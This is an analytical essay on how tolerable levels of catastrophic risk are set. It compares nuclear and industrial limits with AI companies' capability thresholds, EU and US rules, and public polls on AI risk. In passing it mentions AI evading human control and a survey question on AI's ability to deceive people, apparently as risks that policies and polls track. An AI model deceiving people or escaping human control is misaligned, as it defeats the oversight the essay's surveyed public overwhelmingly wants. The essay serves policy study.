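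The limits came under public pressure once, at the inquiry into another proposed reactor, Hinkley Point C. The inspector, Michael Barnes, wanted the risk to any member of the public to be no more than 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general but adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations. HSE described the benchmark as broadly achievable, so the concession placed little extra burden on the industry. Barnes also suggested that the average risk to workers at a plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make that a standard, because a company could lower its average just by counting more low-risk staff.

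### From 50 deaths to a million

A limit on each person's risk ignores how many people an accident could kill at once, which is the weakness Bernthal described. To address it, British regulators looked at Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where people live next to oil and gas installations. HSE had surveyed the island and called for improvements. A government advisory committee later judged the remaining risk, which it estimated as a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 500 people, to be just tolerable.

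This was again an inference from a risk that people already lived with, but it was better than most of Starr's because the number had been examined before the installations were allowed to continue. Public inquiries had studied the Canvey survey in detail, and Parliament had debated it.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) kept the same frequency but lowered the number of deaths. The risk of an accident killing 50 or more people became intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE later estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 hazardous sites in Britain exceeded a limit of this kind, so the criterion was stricter than existing practice at some sites.

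Regulators often show such limits as a line on a graph. The number of deaths runs along the bottom, and the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least that many runs up the side. Each step along either axis multiplies the figure by ten. The advisory committee's line falls one step for every step across, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely. The chance multiplied by the number of deaths then stays the same. Starting from HSE's figure of 50 deaths, the line is

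highest tolerable yearly chance = 0.01 ÷ number of deaths

This gives 1 in 100 million a year for a million deaths, a toll that people fear from AI but not from a chemical plant.

The answer is very different if the line is steeper. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites have required an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely. The last column of this table applies that slope to the British starting point.

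| Deaths | Ten times the deaths, a tenth of the chance | Ten times the deaths, a hundredth of the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

At a million deaths, the limits set by the two slopes differ by a factor of 20,000, and which slope is right can't be settled from accident records. The gentler slope gives every death equal weight. Its defenders can argue that a family's loss is no smaller when the victim dies alone, and that a country that pays extra to prevent large accidents will have less money to prevent small ones.

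The case for a steeper slope is that disasters do damage beyond the deaths they cause. HSE observes that people take one accident with many deaths more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, partly because it disrupts society and raises questions about who was responsible. The advisory committee made no adjustment for this, but HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that judgements about cost should reflect the possibility of many people dying at once. In Britain, this extra concern therefore affects how much a company must spend, even where it does not change the slope.

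Extending the line to a million deaths assumes that such an event is exactly 20,000 times as bad as an industrial accident that kills 50. A country can rebuild after the industrial accident with its hospitals, courts and government intact, but a million deaths might leave it unable to rely on any of them.

The limit also applies to each site separately. HSE warned that each reactor in a programme adds to the country's total risk. If 20 sites each had a 1-in-100-million chance per year of an accident that killed a million people, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 1 in 5 million per year.

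Nobody could confirm that a site had met such a limit. HSE warned against taking even a one-in-a-million estimate literally, because analysts can never be sure they have thought of everything that might go wrong. A reactor's risk is still much easier to estimate than that of something new, because engineers know the failure rates of its pumps and valves from long use elsewhere.

### Whether the public had agreed

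There was no broad agreement about nuclear power when regulators chose these numbers. *Social Issues and Energy Alternatives* (1980) describes a survey of seventeen American groups, chosen because they were expected to range from supporters of nuclear power to opponents. In the late 1980s, after Chernobyl, large majorities of Americans told pollsters they opposed building more reactors. People on both sides wanted to avoid a meltdown, but that shared goal did not commit them to 0.1% or to 1 in 10,000.

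HSE wrote that "Parliament and the public" had to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks, and it published the comments it received. But Parliament has never put the 1-in-10,000 limit into a statute. The engineers' *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* goes too far when it claims that elected representatives in Parliament define the public attitude to major industrial risks. Parliament defined the duty to reduce risk and set up the regulator, but it left the regulator to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

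Regulators sometimes set numerical criteria before research into public feeling took place. HSE set its criterion of 50 deaths in 2001. The UK government's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* includes studies of the risks that people particularly dread, with focus groups planned for August 2003.

In 1992 HSE reported little serious challenge to its approach, except sometimes from companies that objected to the cost. British nuclear guidance from 2020, quoted by Koessler and colleagues, still used the same figures, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Officials could have changed them without a new law, so regulators and industry are presumably content with them, but no large party has ever tested voters' support for them by campaigning for a different limit.

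Some revisions had little to do with public opinion. The legal limit on a worker's yearly radiation dose was 50 millisieverts, and new guidance effectively cut it to 20 because scientists had concluded that radiation was more dangerous than they had thought. The tolerable risk of death did not change. Officials can reasonably call a revision technical when the science changes but the accepted risk stays the same.

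American support for nuclear power has changed a lot while the NRC's 0.1% has stayed the same. In Gallup's polls, support was 62% in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. But Gallup asks whether people favour nuclear energy, and someone who says yes may be thinking of electricity bills or climate change. Neither the fall nor the recovery shows that people changed their minds about how much risk a plant may impose on its neighbours.

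Regulators set numerical limits on risk before the public had agreed on an acceptable level, and there is no good evidence that the public agreed on one later. A weaker kind of agreement did develop, especially in Britain, where most politicians seem content to let a specialist regulator choose the limit. This resembles the acceptance of the EPA's right to set air-quality limits, but the British limits have attracted far less political conflict.

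People have not come to agree on what to give up for safety either. According to the National Academies, opposition to the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, dates back to the 1980s. Much of it concerns who should live near the waste. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the principle of keeping radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable. Six months later, a taskforce appointed by the British government complained that excessive caution had made nuclear projects too expensive.

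## What a capability threshold for AI decides

British and American nuclear regulators each published a yearly chance of death, which anyone could dispute. AI companies mostly define their limits by what a model can do. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls for stronger protections once a model can "significantly help" people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Testers can measure the help by comparing how well students do with and without the model, but someone still has to decide how much help is significant. That decision depends on how probable an attack is, how many people it would kill, what good the model does and how much risk people should accept.

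### Facts and values in a threshold

A company that sets a capability threshold makes five judgements, whether or not it writes them down.

| Judgement | Fact or value? |
|---|---|
| What the system can do | Fact, and testers can measure much of it |
| How far this raises the chance of harm | Fact, but very uncertain |
| How bad the harm would be | Both: the death toll is a fact, but which harms count is a value judgement |
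| What people lose if the company holds the system back | Both: the size of the benefit is a fact, but its worth is a value judgement |
| How much risk is tolerable | Value |

A threshold can define an ability precisely without stating the value judgement behind it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. They single out OpenAI for quantifying its threshold for AI that improves AI, which is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold for the same risk is a doubling of the pace of progress. The two thresholds have different consequences, so neither is simply stricter. But neither company could have derived its figure from an experiment, because each had to decide what pace of progress would be too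 fast.

The chance of harm is a factual matter, but nobody is well placed to estimate it. AI companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on who might want to misuse them. Koessler and colleagues cite this division of information and the shortage of past incidents as two of the reasons why estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

People also disagree about which harms to track. Most of the twelve companies track two to four kinds of risk, such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also includes large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. Someone who thinks mass discrimination is as serious as a cyberattack will find most company policies incomplete, however good the tests are.

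Benefits are even harder to measure on the same scale as deaths. Shipping regulators tried to do this using aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They used airline revenue to work out how much benefit outweighs one death, then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because a scientific discovery can do a lot of good without earning much for the company whose model helped make it.

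How a company divides up the risks affects the total it accepts. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. Anthropic's policy has four capability thresholds. If a company with four thresholds allowed a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 under each, it would accept a total risk of about 4 in 10,000 a year without having stated that figure.

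The period over which risk is measured also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit on the risk over twelve months would suit the business year, but it could leave out the risk from a biological weapon that takes several years to build.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. In any year there is a 2% chance that some group makes a serious attempt to build a biological weapon that could kill a million people. Such an attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding without a certain new AI model and a 1.5% chance with it. The model therefore raises the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. It also speeds up medical research, which saves 500 lives a year.

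added deaths expected each year = (3 − 1) ÷ 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 200

Someone who gives every expected death equal weight would release the model, because it saves 500 lives for an expected cost of 200.

The British industrial limit, extended to an accident with a million deaths, leads to the opposite conclusion. It allows a chance of 1 in 100 million a year, and the model adds 2 in 10,000, which is 20,000 times the limit. The Dutch limit falls more steeply as the number of deaths rises, and the model exceeds it by a factor of 400 million.

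These methods disagree so widely partly because they treat benefits differently. The industrial limit takes no account of the 500 lives. Koessler and colleagues explain that regulators should consider benefits when they set such a limit, and need not do so again each time they apply it. But the British regulators set theirs with the benefits of chemical plants in mind, so extending it to AI assumes that an AI model is worth about as much to society as a chemical plant. That assumption is doubtful because AI might cure diseases.

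Even without the model, the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, already 10,000 times the limit. No rule about AI could bring the total risk down to the limit, so a workable rule would have to restrict the risk a model adds.

Suppose that three people discuss the release. Anna and Ben both want to allow any model that saves more lives than it is expected to take. With 500 lives saved, they would tolerate an added chance of up to 5 in 10,000. Anna accepts the estimates above. Ben thinks the yearly chance of a serious attempt by terrorists is 8% rather than 2%. On his figures, the model adds 8 in 10,000, or 800 expected deaths, so he would stop it.

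Clara agrees with Anna about all the facts. But she thinks a death in a disaster that could bring down a whole society should count three times as much as a death that a new medicine prevents. She therefore counts the 200 expected deaths as 600, so she would stop the model too.

| | Added yearly chance | Expected deaths | Weight on each death | Total to set against 500 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
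| Anna | 2 in 10,000 | 200 | 1 | 200 | Release |
| Ben | 8 in 10,000 | 800 | 1 | 800 | Stop |
| Clara | 2 in 10,000 | 200 | 3 | 600 | Stop |

Anna and Ben tolerate the same risk, and a good intelligence report on terrorist groups might settle their argument, though no such report would settle Anna's argument with Clara. Yet if Ben and Clara worked at an AI company, they would vote for the same capability threshold, and nobody reading it could tell whether the company was worried about terrorists or especially averse to large disasters.

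How cautious to be when the risk is uncertain is another value judgement. If experts put the added chance anywhere from 0.2 to 20 in 10,000, the expected deaths range from 20 to 2,000. A company that uses a middling estimate may release the model, while a cautious regulator that uses the highest will stop it. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. That is sensible, but it does not determine how large the margin should be, and a large margin means that some people will die without medicines the model would have helped to find.

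Experience would not help much either. Over ten years, the model would save about 5,000 lives and add about 0.2% to the chance of an attack. The decade would almost certainly pass without an attack, even if releasing the model had been a mistake.

The example also takes for granted what to compare the model with. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, the chance of an attack may be 3 in 10,000 anyway, and a company can argue that releasing its model adds no risk. The rival could have made the same argument if it expected the company to release its model. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's policy and an earlier version of Anthropic's that let the company judge its safeguards relative to what competitors were doing.

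### Growth against extinction

Some people expect far greater benefits from AI than 500 lives saved a year, and fear far worse harms than a million deaths. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, society can run an AI that raises living standards by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it, then switches it off and keeps the gains.

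Jones assumes that people today value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. As they get richer, this ratio rises, because they have more to lose and another dollar does less for them. His rule is to keep the AI running until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 10. How soon the left-hand side climbs from 6 to 10 depends on risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly extra income loses its value. When it is 1, every doubling of income is worth the same, and when it is 2, doubling today's income is worth as much as going from that doubled income to unlimited wealth.

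| Risk aversion | Years the AI runs | Living standards at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

A modest change in one assumption about human tastes lowers the tolerable risk of extinction from one in three to one in twenty-five. Economists have not agreed on the right value for this assumption, and it probably differs from person to person.

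The decision depends as much on the yearly risk as on society's preferences. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side falls to 5, which is below today's ratio of 6. Society should then never switch the AI on, whichever row of the table describes its preferences. Nobody can measure the yearly risk well enough to tell 1% from 2%.

Jones also considers an AI that cures diseases. In that case, highly risk-averse people accept much more danger, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra money does. Longer lives are therefore a better reason than wealth to take risks, provided that the AI delivers them.

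The model assumes a single decision-maker with one set of preferences, so it doesn't show how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. In its simple form, it also counts only people alive now. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse because it prevents future generations from existing should accept less risk than the table gives. The model is still a useful check on claims that the benefits of AI obviously outweigh the danger, or obviously don't, because either conclusion can follow from reasonable assumptions.

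### Who draws the lines now

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become "intolerable". Raman and colleagues note that the pledge called for input from a range of trusted outsiders. When Stelling and colleagues rated the companies' policies, they found twelve to assess. None stated how much risk the company would accept in terms of both probability and severity.

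Anthropic had published the first such policy in September 2023. In earlier versions, the company promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, a "comprehensive rewrite" (Anthropic 2026), took effect in February 2026 and dropped that promise. The policy now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit the company to following those recommendations on its own.

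Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI policy research institute, concludes on balance that honesty about such constraints is better than promises the company won't keep. That seems right. But the rewrite also makes the risk Anthropic will accept depend on how its rivals behave. The argument for this relies on Anthropic's prediction that a pause by one company would make the world less safe, and Anthropic would lose money by pausing.

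Anthropic's four capability thresholds contain no probabilities, but the company promises regular risk reports that explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Outside experts may review these reports, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company has the power to approve the reviewers. Such review is a real check on the company's reasoning, but Anthropic still decides how much risk the benefits justify.

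OpenAI's policy counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of such harm the company would accept.

In the version they rated, the policy had two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI committed to halting development at the Critical level if its safeguards fell short, but it described the necessary security in detail only for the High level. At the Critical level, the company would therefore have to judge for itself whether its safeguards were good enough, though it might judge well. Outsiders can test whether a public model refuses dangerous requests, but they cannot check whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because OpenAI never stated a limit for it.

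The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks companies to be more explicit. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must define their own criteria for when a risk is acceptable, justify them, and allow a margin of safety. They send the resulting policy to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission endorsed it. The Code does not set a probability, so public officials have approved a procedure for choosing the level of risk without choosing the level themselves.

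An earlier argument about the AI Act illustrates what can go wrong when a law does not address trade-offs openly. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examines draft rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or help the police. The Commission's draft required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no allowance for cost. Europe had already tried this with medical devices. Manufacturers could not tell when to stop making a product safer, and some consultants advised them to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Manufacturers still weighed cost against safety, but inspectors no longer saw the analysis.

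Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's draft, which let companies weigh costs and benefits openly and act reasonably. They also thought that regulators and the people affected should have a say in what counts as acceptable, since that is a value judgement. The Clean Air Act has a similar weakness, because it bars officials from considering costs, so they have to present their choice of limit as a reading of the health evidence.

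California and New York law both now set the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 people dead or seriously injured. New York's legislature first passed a bill with a threshold of 100, which lawmakers and the governor lowered to 50 in the final text. California's law covers a "foreseeable and material" risk of such an event but doesn't specify a probability. These figures have more democratic legitimacy than anything in a company policy because elected politicians approved them. But they mainly determine which risks a company must write about, and the company still chooses how much of each risk to accept.

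Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for much larger harms than the statutes do, such as a threat to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. It deals with the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. A disaster that killed 60 people would therefore be a catastrophe under California law but probably not under the policy that guides the company's main safety decisions.

| Policy or law | Size of harm | Probability | Who approved it |
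|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Threats to human existence or to global systems | None in its capability thresholds | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's policy | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | OpenAI |
| EU Code of Practice | Each company applies its own criteria | Left to each company | The Commission endorsed the Code, and each company writes its own criteria |
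| California and New York | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | No number | Legislatures and governors |

The laws and the company policies also depend on one another. GovAI notes that the company policies served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. California now requires large developers to publish such a policy, and Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to promise less, since a company that finds its threshold inconvenient can publish a weaker one and explain why.

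### Whether companies settle values unseen

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of taking over a decision that belongs to the public. They argue that because legislatures and regulators have not agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable, technologists have applied their own tolerances. They are mainly concerned with military uses of AI, where they think talk of an arms race with China has become an excuse for lower safety standards. Anthropic's rewrite of its commitments because of what competitors might do gives their argument some support outside the military.

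Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI unfavourably with nuclear power, and cite Chauncey Starr's view that in a democracy a technical expert's job ends with measuring the risk. They say elected representatives, regulators and experts settled earlier safety limits through broad democratic deliberation. But the American nuclear regulator chose its 0.1% limit itself, and Congress never voted on it. Starr also went beyond measuring risk. Khlaaf and Myers West quote his recommendation that the upper limit for nuclear risk be about 1 death in 10,000 people a year, which is a judgement about what is acceptable.

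The nuclear regulators had two advantages over today's AI companies. They published their numbers in draft and asked for comments, and they did not own the reactors. A company that sets its own AI threshold gains from a loose one, while most of the people who would die in a catastrophe are not its customers, employees or shareholders. Even an honest company could be swayed by arguments that suit its launch schedule.

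The rating by Stelling and colleagues tests part of the charge. One of its criteria is whether a company has a structured way to seek the public's views on how much risk to accept, or must consult a regulator in some circumstances. Almost all of the twelve companies scored 0%. Google DeepMind got 10% for drawing on published research and on information shared with other companies, though neither involves asking the public. These are poor results, given that the companies had promised in Seoul to involve outsiders. But the researchers looked only at the policies, and a company may have consulted people without mentioning it there. The rating also came too early to cover Anthropic's rewrite.

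It is fair to call these judgements "unseen", but that doesn't mean anyone set out to hide them. If a company published a risk limit of 1 in a million a year today, it would have no reliable way to tell whether it was meeting that limit.

Koessler and colleagues accept much of this criticism and think regulators would have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, but they reach a different conclusion than Khlaaf and Myers West do. Because the judgements are difficult and people will disagree about them, they want companies to start now to state how much risk they accept, while regulators work on their own limits. A limit is harder to bend if the company wrote it down before testing the model. If companies stated the risk they accept, people could also notice if one was accepting ten times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

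This is a good answer to the complaint that the judgements are hidden, but only a partial answer to the complaint about who makes them. If a company in the worked example published a limit of 5 in 10,000, Clara could see what she objected to, but she would have no more power to change it. Publishing a strict limit also tempts a company to lower its estimate of the risk from a model it wants to sell, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. Estimates of AI risk are so uncertain that outsiders would struggle to prove a low estimate wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate experts estimate each step towards an attack without working out the overall risk.

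Raman and colleagues would give the public a slightly larger role, recommending that companies and governments set thresholds by deliberating with everyone who has a stake in them. To prepare their own recommendations, they held a meeting in Berkeley and an online workshop with people from universities, companies, government and campaign groups. This group was broader than a company's own staff, but most participants specialised in AI or its regulation, and their willingness to accept a risk may differ from the general public's.

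## Whether the public agrees on acceptable catastrophic AI risk

Pollsters have been asking the public about dangerous AI since at least 2023. They have mostly asked whether AI is a threat and whether governments should regulate it. They have rarely asked how much danger people would accept, which is different from how much people expect. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that an AI researcher may use a 10% chance of disaster as shorthand for great uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

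### Keeping AI under human control

People broadly agree on the goal of keeping AI under human control. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, and 8% disagreed. Agreement was almost identical among Democrats (84%) and Republicans (83%). A slightly larger share of voters, 86%, favoured a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

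The respondents were volunteers from online panels, and the institute weighted their answers to match the population. A bigger weakness is that it asked them to agree or disagree with these statements. Some people agree with anything that sounds sensible, and the statements did not mention any drawbacks. When the institute made people choose between oversight and a lighter approach, support for oversight ranged from 62% to 78%. This range is a better guide to opinion than the 82%, and it still shows a large majority in favor.

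The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a similar result the year before. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64% wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, or developed only after it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. This group included 30% who wanted it never to exist. Another 16% accepted normal business development or wanted development to go as fast as possible.

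Before answering, these respondents read a description of superhuman AI. It mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and said many researchers believe AI could go from matching experts to far surpassing them within months or even weeks. Most voters have probably never considered that possibility, so the survey measures what people think just after hearing about it.

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, used calmer wording and also found wide support for oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports their representative survey of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. Respondents rated how important it is for a responsible body to monitor and oversee the most capable systems. On a scale up to 10, 48% chose 10 and 78% chose 6 or more.

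Some people support regulating AI for reasons other than catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk were the least effective in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. Someone who wants rules because a chatbot might harm her son has not expressed a view about catastrophic risk, but a poll that asks only about "regulation" will count her with people who fear extinction.

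A minority does not share the concern. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Of those who gave reasons for disagreeing, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8% thought AI would stay under human control. Many others thought different threats were more urgent. Better evidence could persuade those who doubt the danger, but people who rank other problems higher may disagree about values.

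### A ban, standards or no regulation

The AI Policy Institute also asked voters to choose between pairs of policies, and some of the answers look contradictory. When the choice was between no regulation and a ban on AI more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. But when the alternative to the ban was mandatory safety and security standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

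A person who ranks standards first, a ban second and no regulation last would give both answers, choosing the ban over no regulation in the first question and standards over the ban in the second. In the institute's third pairing, 78% preferred standards to no regulation and 8% preferred no regulation, which also fits this ranking.

The three results are enough to estimate how many people hold each ranking, assuming each person answered consistently and nobody ranked standards last. The 21% who prefer a ban to standards must then also prefer a ban to no regulation. Subtracting them from the 63% who prefer a ban to no regulation leaves 42% of voters who would accept a ban but prefer standards. Similarly, subtracting the 8% who prefer no regulation to standards from the 17% who prefer no regulation to a ban leaves 9% who want standards but would rather have no regulation than a ban.

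| Ranking, from best to worst | Estimated share of voters |
|---|---|
| Standards, ban, no regulation | 42% |
| Ban, standards, no regulation | 21% |
| Standards, no regulation, ban | 9% |
| No regulation, standards, ban | 8% |
| Unsure between a ban and no regulation | 20% |

The electorate's preferences were consistent. A confused electorate might have preferred standards to a ban, a ban to no regulation, and no regulation to standards. The institute found the same pattern with local data centres. 57% wanted to ban a data centre when the alternative was one with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was one with guardrails, although the ban was worded identically. The institute interprets support for a ban mainly as a refusal to leave AI unregulated, and that seems right.

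The answers are harder to reconcile with the 82% who wanted no smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it. The temporary ban in the survey was similar. It would have lasted until research proved more powerful systems safe, though it would have started sooner, because a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. Yet only 21% preferred the ban when they could have standards instead. Many people who agree that companies should prove control first apparently hope that standards will ensure it without stopping development.

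The word "standards" also leaves the acceptable level of risk open. The institute described standards that would prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons and AI from evading human control. Taken literally, that means no risk at all, which a regulator could achieve only through a ban. A voter who pictured a yearly safety report and one who pictured a one-in-a-million limit on risk could both have chosen standards.

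### How much risk people would accept

The closest thing to a survey on the acceptable level of catastrophic AI risk is a survey of 933 Australians. Noetel (2026), a psychologist at the University of Queensland who worked on it, describes some of the results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* and uses them to argue for regulation. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report to November 2025.

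In that survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Somebody still has to decide what "as safe as aviation" means for AI, even though this looks like a settled preference for a specific level because anyone can check aviation's accident statistics. Noetel gives the risk of death as 1 in 30 million per flight, and the total as about 150 deaths a year. But a flight is short and carries a few hundred people, while an AI catastrophe might happen once and kill millions.

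It could mean that AI may kill no more people in an average year than airlines do. For a catastrophe with a million deaths, the highest acceptable chance would then be

150 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,700 a year

"Aviation standards" could also mean that the yearly chance of the catastrophe should be no higher than the 1 in 30 million chance of dying on a single flight, which is about 4,500 times stricter. Noetel's figure of 4,000 appears to compare average deaths. Multiplying it by 150 gives 600,000 deaths a year, roughly the toll of the five daily airliner crashes in his opening example. That method gives every death equal weight, an assumption Clara rejected. People who agree on "aviation standards" may therefore disagree about the limit by a factor of thousands.

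In another of Noetel's results, half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending human life by 20 years. A person who cared only about living longer should accept. Suppose that the catastrophe would kill everyone, and that a woman expects to live another 40 years. If she accepts the offer, she has a 99% chance of living another 60 years, which averages 59.4 years. She would gain by accepting at any risk below one third.

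So the half who refused a 1% risk must have had some other reason. They may value humanity's survival far above their own extra years, or think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives at any odds. They may also have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, even though they were asked to assume it would. New evidence could persuade only those who doubted the benefits.

The public has not agreed to accept a risk that half the population refuses, but this result does not show whether it would agree to a lower one. To find out, a pollster would have to repeat the question at 0.1%, 0.01% and so on until only a small minority refused, and then vary the benefits. Noetel reports no answers for risks below 1% in this bargain. The limits that nuclear and industrial regulators use range from 0.1% down to one in a million a year.

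*Bounding the Black Box* finds no consensus on acceptable failure rates for some uses of AI and concludes that public deliberation would have to create one. The lack of surveys doesn't prove that people disagree, but it does mean that anyone who now writes a number into a law, mandate or company policy cannot honestly claim it came from the public.

### Why a poll may not find the number

Tiny probabilities are hard to ask about. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents estimated the likelihood that AI would cause human extinction in the next decade or two, using a slider from 0 to 100% in steps of 1%. For someone who thought the chance was 1 in 10,000, the closest options were 0 and 1%, which is 100 times too high. Respondents also answered questions about how bad extinction would be for society and whether to speed up, slow down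 or pause AI, but these questions were not about what chance of extinction would be acceptable.

A finer scale might not help much. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* warns that people who answer in probabilities may not understand what the numbers imply, and that the wording and the available options could easily sway them. Few people have a practical feel for the difference between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, although an industry could run 100 times as many dangerous plants at the second level for the same total risk.

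Specialists' answers also vary with the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes researchers who thought that the survey's framing, and the funding of the group behind it, tilted the results towards alarm. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of one question to the audience of a talk at Harvard. The audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and they had to pick from ranges instead of writing their own number.

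Polls of the general public also produce very different answers. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026 thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. According to Android Central's summary of an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, most expect AI to outdo ordinary people and "maybe even one day destroy us all". Both polls can be accurate, because people can think AI might one day destroy humanity without thinking it likely.

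Public knowledge of AI is also uneven. Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI can already do and rated the knowledge of 24% as high, 61% as middling and 15% as low. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people. Those who knew more tended to worry more. In the high group, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% in the low group. This doesn't prove that learning about AI makes people worry, since those who already worry may read more about it. However, people who use AI every day or work in technology, who presumably also know something about it, were more open to unrestricted development.

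Some answers in the same survey conflict. Among people who work on AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development. At least 52% must therefore have supported heavily regulated development too, so some respondents backed both. They may have clicked through the list of proposals without comparing them. A legislator can hardly use such answers to choose between policies, let alone to set a numerical level of acceptable risk.

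However, people can disagree about risk without being confused about it. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked people how willing they are to take risks in general, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each additional point was associated with about 0.2 points more support for developing AI, so the people most willing to take risks were about 2 points more supportive than the most cautious. A cautious person and a bold one could both understand the evidence and its probabilities fully and still want different limits.

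### What people would give up

Noetel's survey did measure how long a delay people would accept in exchange for greater safety. Four in five respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it reduced the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported delays of as long as 50 years. Most respondents would be dead or very old before a 50-year delay ended, so those who supported one were apparently willing to go without the benefits of advanced AI altogether.

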